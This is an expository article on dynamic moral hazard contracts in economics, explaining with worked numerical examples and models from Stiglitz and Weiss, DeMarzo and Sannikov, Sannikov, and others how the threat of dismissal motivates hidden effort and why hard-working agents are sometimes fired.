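# Termination after Poor Performance in Dynamic Moral Hazard Contracts

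## Hidden effort, noisy results and the use of dismissal

Termination after poor performance is one way a long-term contract can motivate people whose work is hard to observe. An owner who hires a manager sees the year's accounts, and a bank that lends to a small firm sees whether it repays, but neither sees how much care went into the result. Economists study these arrangements with principal-agent models, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* and offers a contract that ties pay, and often the future of the relationship, to results. In many of these models, the principal's best contract ends the relationship once the agent's record is bad enough. Because results also depend on luck, such a contract will sometimes end the relationship with an agent who did everything right.

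### What the principal can and cannot see

Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue in *The Theory of Incentives I* that incentive problems arise when the parties want different things and the agent has information that the principal lacks. Different aims alone would cause no trouble, since the principal could write the desired conduct into the contract and check it. The missing information may concern the agent's costs or abilities, or it may concern the agent's actions, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The agent chooses how hard or how honestly to work, and the principal can infer that choice only from results.

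Those results are *performance signals*, and they are noisy. A shop's sales can fall because the manager is lazy or because the council digs up the road outside. Effort makes a good signal more likely but does not guarantee one, and a lazy agent can still get one by luck.

An agent with enough money could pay for failures, but most employees and many small borrowers don't have enough. Models capture this with *limited liability*, meaning that the principal can never make the agent pay. The worst penalty is then dismissal without pay. How much dismissal hurts depends on the agent's *outside option*, the payoff the agent gets after the relationship ends. The principal has an outside option too. In *Termination as an incentive device*, Grochulski and Zhang (2023) interpret the agent's outside option as the value of being unemployed and looking for work. The firm's is the remaining value of its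 project, either in liquidation or with a new agent after the cost of finding one.

The contract must also be binding. Laffont and Martimort assume a court that enforces it and punishes deviations. *Dynamic Principal Agent Models* (Hoffmann and Pfeil, 2012) counts the principal's ability to commit to a long-term contract among its crucial assumptions. This assumption is demanding for dismissal, as the numbers below show.

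### Why the agent earns more than the effort costs

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.5 if the agent shirks. Working costs the agent 1. A success brings the principal 7 and a failure costs the principal 8, so a working agent produces 4 on average (0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 8), while a shirking agent loses the principal 0.5. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average money, and both get zero if they part. Effort is worthwhile because the relationship creates a surplus of 3 when the agent works, after subtracting the cost of effort.

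The principal cannot pay for effort directly, so the contract pays a bonus for success. Working raises the chance of success by 0.3 and costs the agent 1, so the bonus must be at least 3.33 to make work worthwhile. At that minimum, an agent who works collects the bonus with probability 0.8 and has expected pay of 2.67. The 1.67 above the cost of effort is a *rent*.

The principal cannot bargain this rent away, because an agent who took the job and shirked would still succeed half the time and collect 1.67 on average. Working must leave the agent at least as well off.

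Fines would remove the rent. If the principal paid 1.67 for a success and collected 1.67 for a failure, the gap in pay between the two outcomes would still be 3.33, so the agent would still work, but expected pay would drop to 1. Without fines, the principal keeps only 1.33 of the surplus of 3. More generally, according to the textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, hidden effort causes no inefficiency when the agent is risk-neutral and can carry all the risk, though in practice a firm often cannot shift all of it onto a manager.

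Rents can even lead the principal to give up on effort. If a success in the example is instead worth 5 and a failure costs nothing, effort raises average output from 2.5 to 4. This gain of 1.5 exceeds the effort cost of 1, so effort is still worth having. But the principal would have to pay 2.67 for it and would keep 1.33, whereas asking for no effort and paying nothing leaves 2.5. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) list this tension between incentives and rents among the main trade-offs of the theory in their survey *Moral Hazard*, along with the tension between incentives and risk-sharing. A chapter also titled *Moral Hazard* works through the case of a risk-averse agent, who wants a premium for accepting uncertain pay. If the premium is large enough, the principal does better to settle for no effort or not to hire at all.

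### Replacing part of the bonus with the threat of dismissal

Consider a version of the original example in which the task is done twice, with the same numbers each time. There is no discounting, so money next period counts the same as money today. The principal could offer the one-period contract twice. The agent would work both times and expect a total rent of 3.33, and the principal would expect a profit of 2.67.

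Now suppose the principal announces that the agent will be dismissed after a first-period failure. If the agent stays, the second period runs as before, with a bonus of 3.33 and a rent of 1.67 for the agent. A first-period success therefore earns the agent that period's bonus plus a continued job worth 1.67, while a failure earns nothing. The total reward for success must still be 3.33. Since the continued job provides half of that, the first-period bonus can fall to 1.67.

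Hoffmann and Pfeil give the general condition for two periods. The gap in today's payoff between success and failure, plus the gap in discounted future payoff, must be at least the cost of effort divided by the resulting increase in the probability of success. Here that ratio is 1/0.3. The future payoff, known as *promised value* or continuation value, enters the condition in the same way as today's payoff.

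The principal now expects to pay 1.33 in the first period instead of 2.67, a saving of 1.33. But an agent who works still fails 20% of the time, and the principal then loses a second period that would have brought a profit of 1.33, so the expected loss is 0.27. A second period is worth 3 to the two parties together, so their expected joint loss is 0.60.

| | One-period contract, twice | Dismissal after a first failure |
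|---|---|---|
| First-period bonus | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Second-period bonus | 3.33 | 3.33, if the agent is still employed |
| Principal's expected profit | 2.67 | 3.73 |
| Agent's expected rent | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Total for both | 6.00 | 5.40 |

The principal gains although the firing destroys value. The agent's loss pays for both the principal's gain and the waste.

Under the threat of dismissal, the agent gains 1.67 from a first-period success and loses a job worth 1.67 after a failure, the same pattern as in the contract that uses fines. Dismissal replaces the fine that limited liability rules out. But a fine transfers 1.67 from the agent to the principal, whereas dismissal costs the agent 1.67 and the principal another 1.33, so a principal who could collect fines would never fire anyone in this example.

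Postponing pay alone would not achieve the same saving. If the principal keeps the agent after a failure and still wants effort in the second period, the agent expects a rent of 1.67 even after failing. An agent who succeeds must expect 3.33 more than that, whether the money comes now or later, so the total cost is the same as for two separate contracts. To save anything, the principal has to remove the second-period rent after a failure, which means giving up second-period effort as well. Dismissal is the cheaper way to do this, since keeping an idle agent loses the principal 0.5.

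The threat of dismissal is so profitable here partly because successes are four times as common as failures. The principal saves 1.67 on every first-period success and gives up a profitable second period only after a failure. With the rent held fixed, the threat would cost more than it saved only if the second period's profit exceeded 6.67.

Once the agent has failed, both parties would prefer to drop the rule, because enforcing it loses the principal 1.33 and the agent 1.67, and the first period's effort is already in the past. Yet an agent who expects the rule to be dropped will not work for a first bonus of 1.67, since working would bring the agent 0.33 in that period after the cost of effort and shirking would bring 0.83. The saving therefore depends on the principal's ability to make the threat binding in advance, through an enforceable contract or a reputation worth protecting.

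The threat of dismissal is also weaker when the agent has good alternatives. If a fired agent could find something worth 1 in the second period, he would lose only 0.67 by being dismissed, and the first bonus would have to rise to 2.67. If he could immediately find an equally good job, the bonus would have to be the full 3.33 again.

Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory*, analysed a similar example with two periods, risk-neutral parties and an agent without wealth. In their model, the second period's incentives reward success and punish failure in the first, and the principal induces more second-period effort after a success than after a failure. Dismissal is the extreme case, in which the agent exerts no effort after a failure. Nieken and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, found some support for the general idea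 in laboratory experiments on two-period problems of this kind. Principals can benefit from contracts in which later terms depend on early results, even though the two periods are technologically independent.

### Stiglitz and Weiss on loans, and the use of the idea for jobs

Stiglitz and Weiss (1983) gave an early statement of termination as an incentive in *Incentive effects of terminations* and applied it to credit and labor markets. In their two-period credit model, each borrower receives a loan and then chooses from a set of projects whose riskiness the lender cannot observe. Borrowers who default do not bear the whole loss, so risky projects look better to them than to the lender.

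Before deciding on a second loan, the lender learns whether the borrower repaid the first. Risky projects default more often, so a default is evidence of a risky choice, though far from proof. By making the second loan depend on the first, the lender can influence a choice that only the borrower sees. Stiglitz and Weiss show that competition among lenders can produce contracts in which borrowers pay a high interest rate at first and a low one later if they repay. A borrower who defaults pays a higher rate or gets no second loan. Like the second-period rent above, the cheap second loan is something the borrower can lose, and the prospect of losing it pushes borrowers toward safer projects.

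The model may also have equilibria in which some lenders do not punish a first default. It assumes that lenders can commit to refusing a second loan that both sides would by then like to make, but cannot commit to keeping the second-period interest rate unchanged. Stiglitz and Weiss do not explain why the first commitment should be easier to keep than the second.

After a run of bad luck, a borrower can face worse terms than someone with a plainly worse project, and may lose access to credit just when it would make recovery possible. Lenders refuse credit even when lending would serve their short-run interest, because a lender known to relent would have less control over the next borrower's choices.

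In the labor market, the corresponding threat is dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) built a model of a whole economy around it, though they said the idea of using firing as discipline was not new and pointed to Guillermo Calvo's 1981 work. In their account, firms that find shirking especially costly offer higher wages than other firms, even to identical workers, because workers lose more when they are fired from a better-paid job.

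Many of these labor models have no bonus because they assume that no court could verify how well the employee performed. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe the resulting contract, in which the employer pays an agreed wage as long as the employee's past performance has been satisfactory and dismisses the employee otherwise. They observe that this looks more like a real employment contract than the elaborate pay schedules of standard principal-agent theory. They also report Shapiro and Stiglitz's conclusion that such contracts necessarily lead to involuntary unemployment. This is consistent with the role of outside options, since a worker who could immediately replace a lost job would have little reason to fear dismissal.

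Later work combined the threat of dismissal with a full schedule of current and future pay. *Equilibrium Layoff As Termination of a Dynamic Contract* models layoffs as the ending of an optimal long-term contract and examines the effects of a government tax on firing. Such a tax changes the contracts that employers offer. Depending on the environment, a higher tax can reduce terminations and make workers better off, or increase terminations and make workers worse off.

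### Firing to motivate and firing on a lower forecast

A principal may also fire an agent because of what the results indicate about the future. Grochulski and Zhang set this case aside to isolate moral hazard, but they note that in practice a firm may fire an agent after learning what type of agent it has hired. A firm may also do so because of a lasting deterioration in its match with the agent.

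In the two-period example, a failure does not change how well the principal expects the agent to perform in the future. The principal knows that the agent worked, since the contract made working the better choice. If kept on, the agent would again succeed with probability 0.8, and a replacement would do no better. The principal fires the agent only to honor a threat that had already made it possible to induce effort with less pay. The credit model of Stiglitz and Weiss has the same structure. All its borrowers are identical, so a default does not indicate that a borrower is a worse prospect than any other.

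If agents differ in ability, or if a project can turn out to be bad, a failure lowers the principal's estimate of what the next period will bring, and ending the relationship may then be the better choice. The principal needs no prior commitment to dismiss the agent and has no reason to regret doing so. Dismissal for this reason would make sense even if the agent had never known it was possible, whereas dismissal meant as an incentive achieves nothing unless the agent expected it.

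An employer who dismisses a manager after two bad years may be keeping a threat credible or giving up on a poor manager. It can be very hard for an outsider to tell which, because the bad years alone fit either explanation.

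## Promised value and the point at which the agent is fired

In the two-period example, the principal had to remember only one result. In a longer relationship, the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. With two possible results a month, there are about 10⁷² after twenty years, and a contract could set a different wage and firing rule for each.

### One number in place of the whole record

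In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, Spear and Srivastava (1987) studied a relationship that repeats forever and in which both parties discount the future. They showed that a single number, the agent's promised value, can summarize the history of the relationship. The promised value is the discounted payoff that the agent can expect from the rest of the contract.

Sannikov (2008) sets out the reasoning in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem*. An agent deciding whether to work today compares the payoff he expects after a good result with the payoff he expects after a bad one. His choice does not depend on whether that payoff will come as a raise, a bonus or a longer spell in the job. Suppose that after some history the principal has promised the agent a payoff worth 5 and plans to deliver it in a wasteful way. The principal can switch to the cheapest plan worth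 5 to the agent without changing any earlier incentive. In the best contract, every history that leaves the agent with a promised value of 5 can therefore lead to the same plan.

Tracking promised value turns a problem with infinitely many periods into a one-period problem that the principal solves each period. Given the current promised value, the principal chooses today's pay, the effort to ask for, and the promised value that follows each possible result. In the earlier example, the promised value at the start of the second period was 1.67 after a success and zero after a failure, and the principal needed no other information about the first period.

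The reduction depends on the principal knowing the agent's wealth. Sannikov notes that if a risk-averse agent can save in secret, his incentives also depend on his hidden savings, so promised value alone no longer describes his situation.

### A manager who can divert cash

DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006), in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, used promised value to work out a complete contract, including the exact point of dismissal. In their model an agent runs a project with the principal's money. Over a short interval of time dt, the project earns

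dY = μ dt + σ dZ.

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of cash flow over a year. The term dZ is Brownian noise, a continuous random fluctuation made up of many small shocks, so the year's cash flow follows a bell curve. Large losses are possible, and the principal has to cover them because the agent has little or no money.

Only the agent sees the true cash flow. The principal relies on the agent's report, so the agent can report less than the project earned and divert the difference. Each diverted dollar is worth λ to the agent, where λ is at most 1, and the rest is lost to the cost of hiding the money. Because diversion creates no value and may waste some, the principal can consider only contracts under which the agent reports honestly.

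The same mathematics applies to hidden effort. Suppose the principal sees the cash flow, but the agent can shirk, which lowers average cash flow by A per year and gives the agent a benefit worth λA. Each dollar the project loses gives the agent a benefit worth λ dollars, as with theft. DeMarzo and Sannikov prove that the same contract is optimal, provided the principal wants effort at all times. If shirking does little damage, the principal may do better by tolerating it after some histories. In one such case, the agent ends up shirking forever on a fixed wage, whereas the original contract would have fired him.

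Both parties are risk-neutral. The principal discounts the future at rate r and the agent at a higher rate γ. If the relationship ends, the agent receives his outside option R and the principal receives the project's liquidation value L.

### How promised value changes from day to day

Write W for the agent's promised value. It changes for three reasons.

Time passes, and a payoff that lies in the future comes closer. To keep the promise to an agent who discounts at rate γ, the principal must let W grow at that rate, like a debt that earns interest. Payment works in the other direction: if the principal pays the agent dI, the amount still owed falls by dI. Finally, W moves with news about the project. If reported cash flow exceeds its average by a dollar, W rises by some amount β, and if it falls short by a dollar, W drops by β. Together these give

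dW = γW dt − dI + β(dY − μ dt).

The last term needs justification, because a contract could in principle respond to news in very complicated ways. Consider the agent's expected payoff over the whole contract, including payments already made and those still to come, all discounted to the starting date. If the agent is honest, this expectation has no predictable drift, since any predictable change would already be included in it. It changes only when news arrives, and the only news is cash flow. The martingale representation theorem, a standard result about Brownian motion, then implies that each change is a multiple of the current surprise in cash flow. The multiple β can vary over time and depend on everything that has happened so far.

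An agent who diverts a dollar gains λ immediately, but his report falls by a dollar and his promised value falls by β. He has no reason to divert cash if β is at least λ. If β were below λ for some period, he could profit by underreporting throughout it. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that keeping β at or above λ is all that incentive compatibility requires, even though the agent could plan elaborate schemes that last for years. Secret saving does not help him in their model either, because savings earn less than his discount rate.

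The principal could make β larger than λ, and the agent would still be honest. But W would then swing more widely and would be more likely to hit the level at which the relationship has to end. Since ending it is wasteful, the principal sets β equal to λ and no higher. The law of promised value becomes

dW = γW dt − dI + λ(dY − μ dt).

A dollar of missing cash therefore costs the agent λ, whether he took it or the project had a bad week.

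### Where dismissal and payment occur

The principal cannot push the agent's promised value, W, below R, because the agent could always divert cash worth γR per year to him until the contract ends and then collect R, which is worth R in total. The project also cannot keep running with honest reports once W has fallen to R, because W would still have to respond to cash flow and the next small shortfall would push it below R. The only way to give the agent exactly R is to dismiss him, so the termination threshold is W = R.

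The agent's alternatives determine this threshold, rather than a judgment about how much bad performance is tolerable. The principal has more control over how far the agent's promised value can rise above R, which depends on when the principal starts paying.

Let b(W) be the highest profit the principal can expect while owing the agent W. The principal can always pay the agent a dollar now and owe a dollar less, so raising W by a dollar never costs more than a dollar, which means b′(W) ≥ −1. When W is low, promising future pay costs the principal less than paying now because the promise also reduces the risk of dismissal, so the principal pays no cash. As W rises, reducing that risk further is worth less, while postponing pay remains costly because the agent is impatient. At some level W₁, postponing pay no longer has an advantage, and the principal pays out any amount that would take W above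 W₁.

Between R and W₁, the principal's profit satisfies the differential equation

r b(W) = μ + γW b′(W) + ½λ²σ² b″(W).

The left side is the return that the principal requires on a contract worth b(W). The right side is the sum of the expected cash flow, the expected change in profit as W grows with interest, and the effect of random swings in W. DeMarzo and Sannikov prove that b is concave (its graph bends downward), so b″ is negative and the swings reduce profit. With a general sensitivity β, the last term would contain β² instead of λ², so the principal chooses the lowest β that keeps the agent honest.

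Three boundary conditions complete the solution. Two are needed to solve an equation of this kind, and one more is needed to locate W₁.

- b(R) = L. When the principal dismisses the agent, the liquidation value is all that remains.
- b′(W₁) = −1. At the payment point, a dollar of promised value costs the principal as much as a dollar of cash.
- b″(W₁) = 0. This condition holds when the principal has chosen the payment point optimally.

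Putting the last two conditions into the differential equation gives r b(W₁) + γW₁ = μ. At W₁, the returns that the two parties require on their shares add up to the expected cash flow.

Bargaining power determines where W starts. If investors compete to fund the project, the agent gets the highest starting value at which investors still recover their capital. If agents compete for the job, the principal picks the starting value that maximizes b. An agent with little bargaining power therefore starts closer to dismissal, and would be fired after fewer bad results, than an equally honest agent with more bargaining power.

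In earlier models that divide time into periods, the principal sometimes has to fire by lottery, so a bad record leads only to a chance of dismissal. In continuous time the lottery is unnecessary, and dismissal depends only on the agent's record. The principal must still commit to the firing rule, as in the two-period example.

### Dismissal as default on a credit line

DeMarzo and Sannikov show that ordinary financial securities can produce the same contract. The agent holds a fraction λ of the firm's shares. The firm also has long-term debt with a fixed coupon and a credit line on which it pays interest at rate γ. The agent decides when to borrow, repay and pay dividends. If the firm misses a coupon or exceeds its credit limit, it defaults, and the lenders shut the project down.

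Let C be the credit limit and M the amount currently borrowed. Then

W = R + λ(C − M), with C = (W₁ − R)/λ.

The agent's promised value, W, exceeds the value of his outside option, R, by λ times the firm's unused credit. A dollar of losses adds a dollar to the credit balance and so lowers W by λ. The agent loses the project if the firm uses all its credit, which brings W down to R, and he starts to pay dividends once the firm has repaid the full balance and W reaches W₁.

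The agent has no reason to steal, because a dollar of dividends brings him λ as a shareholder, the same as a stolen dollar. If he drew all the remaining credit, paid it out as a dividend and let the firm default, he would get λ(C − M) + R, which equals the W he can expect by carrying on. This equality holds only if the annual coupon on the debt is μ − γR/λ − γC. The agent would empty the credit line immediately if the coupon were higher, and if it were lower, he would hoard cash after repaying the line to put off default.

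The credit limit is the largest cumulative loss, including interest, that an agent who has fully repaid the credit line can run up without being fired. DeMarzo and Sannikov calculate that the best limit is larger when cash flow is more volatile, because the agent needs more room, and when average cash flow is higher, because the project is more worth preserving. It is smaller when the liquidation value is high, because dismissal then wastes less, and when the agent is more impatient or has a better outside option. If the agent enjoys running the firm for its own sake, the limit rises, as it does with a worse outside option.

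Some mistakes in designing the contract reduce the principal's profit much more than others. If the agent is more patient than the principal assumed, he builds up a cash reserve and the principal's profit is unaffected, but if he is less patient, he draws the entire credit line and defaults on the first day. In one of DeMarzo and Sannikov's examples, the principal knows only that the agent's discount rate is between 10% and 11%. By designing the contract for 11%, the principal loses at most about 2.5% of the profit they could earn if they knew the exact rate. If they design it for a lower rate and the true rate is higher, they lose about 90%.

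### Four years under the rule

Suppose the principal applies the rule once a year, λ is 0.5, γ is 10%, expected cash flow is 10, the outside option R is 0, and the principal pays the agent whenever W would exceed 8. W starts at 6. Each year it first grows by 10%, then rises by half of any cash flow above 10 or falls by half of any shortfall.

In credit-line terms, the limit is 16, the coupon is 8.4 a year, and the firm starts with a balance of 4. Each year the balance rises by 10% interest plus the coupon, and falls by that year's cash flow.

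| Year | Cash flow | W after interest | Change for the result | W at year end | Credit balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.60 | 0 | 6.60 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.26 | −3 | 4.26 | 7.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.69 | −4 | 0.69 | 14.63 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | −2 | −1.25 | 18.49 |

At the end of year 4 the balance is above the limit of 16, W is below zero, and the principal dismisses the agent. The year 4 result alone does not explain the dismissal, because it was better than the result in either of the two previous years. The same result of 6 in year 1 would have left the agent with a comfortable 4.60, but by year 4 he needed at least 8.49 to keep the job.

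The order of the results also matters. If the 2 and the 4 had come in the first two years, W would have dropped to 2.60 and then to −0.14, and the agent would have been fired after two years. Shortfalls accumulate interest, so a dollar missing in year 1 lowers W by 0.50 at the time but by 0.67 by the end of year 4. Old shortfalls therefore reduce W more than recent ones of the same size, as long as the agent has received no pay in between.

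Good results, by contrast, can give the agent only limited protection because of the payment point. In year 1, a cash flow of 12.80 would have raised W to 8. If the project had earned 20, the principal would have paid the agent 3.60, leaving W at 8. The same three results of 4, 2 and 6 would then have left him with 0.62, barely enough to keep his job. If the project had earned 40, he would have been paid 13.60 but would have been no safer afterward. Even after decades of excellent results, an agent starts the next year with W at 8 at most, and he would be fired after two consecutive years with no cash flow.

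The drop in W from 0.69 to −1.25 is an artifact of the yearly steps, since an agent without money cannot owe 1.25. In the continuous-time model, W has no jumps, so the principal dismisses the agent exactly when W reaches R.

### Why the principal eventually fires every agent

Under this contract, the agent is certain to be fired eventually. Payments keep W from rising above W₁, and from W₁ there is a positive probability p that poor results will bring W down to R within a year. An agent who starts the year with a lower W is at least as likely to be fired, so his chance of keeping his job through the year is at most 1 − p. His chance of keeping it for n years is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

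With the numbers above, any agent is fired after a single year's cash flow of −7.6 or worse. If yearly cash flow has a standard deviation of 10, the probability of such a year is about 4%, so an agent has less than a 2% chance of lasting a century. The chance is even lower because an agent can also be fired after several moderately bad years.

The same conclusion follows from an equation in DeMarzo and Sannikov's appendix for the expected discounted value of a dollar paid at the moment of termination. As the discount rate goes to zero, this becomes the probability q(W) that termination ever happens. It satisfies

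γW q′(W) + ½λ²σ² q″(W) = 0, with q(R) = 1 and q′(W₁) = 0.

Solving for the slope gives q′(W) = k·exp(−γW²/(λ²σ²)) for some constant k. The exponential is never zero, so the condition at W₁ can hold only if k is zero. The probability is then constant, and since it equals 1 at R, it equals 1 everywhere.

The payment point makes dismissal inevitable. If the principal never paid and let the promise grow instead, W would tend to rise faster the higher it was, and some agents would never be fired. With the same numbers and a standard deviation of 10, the equation gives an agent who starts at 6 about a 41% chance of never reaching zero. But a promise of pay that never arrives is worth nothing to the agent. DeMarzo and Sannikov assume that the agent is more impatient than the principal partly because, with equal discount rates, the principal would want to postpone payment forever.

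Even if an agent is certain to be fired eventually, a large credit limit or a stable project can delay the firing for a very long time.

### Leaving after success

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, good results never end the relationship. In the model Sannikov developed alone, the relationship can also end when the agent's promised value gets high enough, because the agent is risk-averse and values extra money less the more he already has.

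The principal sees output X, which follows dX = a dt + σ dZ, where a is the agent's hidden effort. The agent gets utility u(c) from pay c and disutility h(a) from effort, and both parties discount at the same rate r. In the basic version, the agent has no outside job. The principal can still end the relationship in practice by retiring the agent, which means paying him a constant amount forever and asking for no effort.

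When effort can vary continuously, promised value follows

dW = r(W − u(c) + h(a)) dt + r h′(a)(dX − a dt).

As before, the agent's promised value W grows with interest and falls with current pay. It also rises with the cost of current effort, for which the principal must compensate the agent later. How strongly W responds to surprises in output depends on h′(a), the cost to the agent of a little more effort, so the principal must expose the agent to more risk to induce harder work. Sannikov multiplies all payoffs by r, so that W is on the same scale as a yearly flow of utility.

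The principal's profit F(W) satisfies

r F(W) = max { r(a − c) + r(W − u(c) + h(a)) F′(W) + ½r²σ² h′(a)² F″(W) },

where the principal chooses effort a and pay c at every level of W. The terms have the same meaning as in the earlier equation: current profit, the expected movement of W, and the cost of random swings. But now the principal balances them afresh at each level. Effort raises output, but it also adds to what the principal owes and requires more risk, and as a result the best level of effort can both rise and fall as W increases.

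The agent reaches the lower retirement point when his promised value W falls to 0, and he retires with no pay. He can always choose zero effort, which doesn't reduce his utility, so any prospect of future pay would make W positive. A promised value of zero therefore means that he will never be paid again. The lower retirement point exists because there is a limit to how badly off the principal can make the agent. Sannikov observes that if the agent's utility could fall without bound, he might never reach such a point. If the agent has an outside option, he quits when W falls to the value of that option.

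The upper exit comes from an income effect, meaning that the richer the agent is, the more it costs to compensate him for effort. Suppose utility is the square root of pay. Raising the agent's utility by 0.1 costs 0.01 if he currently receives nothing, but 0.21 if he receives 1, because his pay has to rise from 1 to 1.21. After enough good results, the principal owes the agent so much that further effort would cost more than it is worth. The principal then retires him on a generous constant income. At this upper point, the profit from continuing must equal the profit from retirement, and the two profit curves must have the same slope.

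Sannikov's main illustration uses u(c) = √c, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1 and σ = 1. The simulated careers start at the highest promised value at which the principal does not lose money. Although this value is in the lower part of the range, more careers end at the upper point than at zero because the promised value, W, tends to drift upward throughout.

The agent works without pay when W is low, in a range Sannikov calls the probationary interval. It covers every W at which F′(W) ≥ −1/u′(0), where u′(0) is the agent's marginal utility at zero pay. With square-root utility, u′(0) is infinite, so the condition becomes F′(W) ≥ 0 and the interval runs from zero to the W at which the principal's profit peaks. Paying nothing lets W rise as fast as possible, away from the lower exit. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the principal withholds pay for the same reason, but all the way up to W₁. The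 agent in Sannikov's model is risk-averse and values steady income, so pay begins earlier and increases smoothly with W.

Spear and Wang (2005), in *When to Fire a CEO*, had already found both kinds of exit in a discrete-time model. They noted that existing models of dynamic contracts assumed the parties would stay together forever, and they let the firm return to the labor market to replace the agent. The firm fires an agent who has become "too poor to be punished effectively" after a series of bad results, and forces out one who has become "too expensive to motivate" after a series of good results.

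The phrase about poverty also describes the end of the four-year example. With W at 0.69, the agent had almost nothing left to lose, so the principal could no longer keep him honest by threatening a penalty short of firing him.

### How secure is the result on retirement after success?

The upper exit is less general than Sannikov suggested. In *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, Possamaï and Touzi (2020) reworked the model more rigorously and found important gaps in the original proof. They conclude that a "golden parachute", meaning retirement with pay after a period of work, is optimal only in certain circumstances.

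They prove that retirement after success never occurs if the marginal cost of effort is zero at zero effort, h′(0) = 0. The principal can then always obtain a little effort very cheaply, even from a rich agent. Sannikov's assumptions exclude this case because they require the cost of effort to be at least proportional to effort.

They also exclude retirement after success when the first bit of effort is too costly. With square-root utility and an effort cost of ½ka² + ha, where h is now the cost per unit of the first bit of effort, the condition is 4rσ²hk ≥ 1. At every level of promised value, the principal can then earn no more than by retiring the agent immediately, so there is no reason to employ the agent and no retirement after success. This hardly affects Sannikov's account of what happens to agents who are hired. In Sannikov's illustration, r is 0.1, σ is 1, h is 0.4 and k is 1, so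 the left side is 0.16, well below 1. Possamaï and Touzi's numerical solution for that example does show retirement after success.

Their more troublesome example has a less risk-averse agent whose first bit of effort has a small but positive cost. The principal's profit from continuing seems to stay above the profit from retirement however much the agent is owed. This suggests that a positive initial cost of effort does not guarantee that the agent retires once owed enough. But the evidence is a numerical calculation over a limited range, which cannot rule out retirement at a higher promised value.

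Possamaï and Touzi also reject Sannikov's remark that an agent less patient than the principal should take temporary breaks from effort instead of retiring permanently. In their analysis, the solution keeps the same general form when the agent is less patient.

None of these corrections affects the lower exit. In every case they cover with equal discount rates, the agent's effort ends when the promised value reaches zero, whether or not there is an upper retirement point.

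## Why some hard-working agents must be fired

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, every agent reports honestly and the principal eventually fires every one of them. Their assumptions make dismissal certain, but honest agents lose their jobs under almost any contract that uses dismissal to motivate hidden effort. The argument has four premises:

1. The principal cannot see effort and has to act on the record of results.
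2. Any record that a shirking agent can produce, a working agent can produce too.
3. To deter shirking, the principal must fire agents who have certain bad records.
4. The threat succeeds, so agents work.

If all four are true, bad luck will eventually give some working agents a record that requires dismissal. Because no agent shirks, every firing is a *mistaken termination*, the firing of an agent who worked as asked.

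As in the two-period example, the principal knows this at the time and fires the agent only to honor the threat. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls it surprising that the best contract still rewards and punishes as if the principal were inferring effort from results, when there is "nothing to infer".

### How well the premises hold

According to Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an extra signal improves the contract if it carries information about effort that the existing signals lack. For example, when roadworks hurt a shop's sales, the sales of neighboring shops help the principal tell bad luck from laziness, even though the manager has no control over them. Such signals make mistaken terminations rarer, but some will remain as long as a hard-working agent can still end up with a record for which the contract requires dismissal.

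The premise that workers' and shirkers' records overlap can fail. In one of Holmström's examples, output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the principal wants an effort of 5, an agent who complies produces between 5 and 6, so any output below 5 proves that he did not comply. The principal can punish such outputs without ever punishing a worker, and if the penalty is large enough, nobody shirks and the principal fires nobody. A monitor that sometimes catches shirkers and never accuses a worker has the same effect. If the agent loses five times as much from being fired as he gains by shirking, catching one shirker in five is enough. Holmström (1979) considered such monitors of limited interest because they are nearly as good as watching the agent directly.

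A principal can also sometimes deter shirking without firing anyone. A good record has to leave the agent better off than a bad one, and a bonus can create that gap, as it did when the principal offered the one-period contract twice. In that example, the principal fired agents after a failure only to save on bonuses. Firing is harder to avoid when no court could enforce a bonus, as in the contracts MacLeod and Malcomson describe. Bonuses cannot eliminate firing in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, because a long enough run of bad luck can exhaust the agent's promised value, however high it starts.

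Finally, some real agents will shirk whatever the contract says, because they misjudge the threat of being fired or find effort unusually burdensome. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents shirk, and the principal fires 10% of workers and 30% of shirkers. The principal then fires 95 workers and 15 shirkers, so 86% of the fired agents had worked as asked, compared with all of them if everyone works. The other 35 shirkers keep their jobs, and are cases of *mistaken retention*.

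### Which records should count against the agent

A principal who cannot avoid mistaken terminations can still choose which records lead to them. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives an example with three possible levels of output and these probabilities:

| | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Agent shirks | 50% | 40% | 10% |
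| Likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 4 | 0.2 |

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the agent shirked divided by its probability if he worked. Low output is the worst result for the principal, but its ratio is only slightly above one, because workers produce it almost as often as shirkers do. Middle output has a ratio of four, so the principal should punish that instead.

Suppose shirking is worth 1 to the agent. If the principal punishes low output, shirking raises the chance of punishment by only 10 percentage points, so deterring it takes a penalty of 10, and an agent who works loses 4 on average. If the principal punishes middle output instead, shirking raises the chance by 30 points, so a penalty of 3.33 is enough, and an agent who works loses 0.33 on average.

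This rule would fail if the agent could destroy output, since he would turn a middle result into a low one. In many settings, though, worse results are stronger evidence of shirking, so the problem does not arise.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for contracts with two levels of pay. The agent runs a noisy system, such as a generator that helps stabilize a power grid, and chooses between high and low effort. In the best two-level contract, the principal pays the higher amount if the likelihood of the whole series of measurements under high effort, divided by its likelihood under low effort, passes a threshold. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about the most reliable way to distinguish two hypotheses.

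### What mistaken terminations cost

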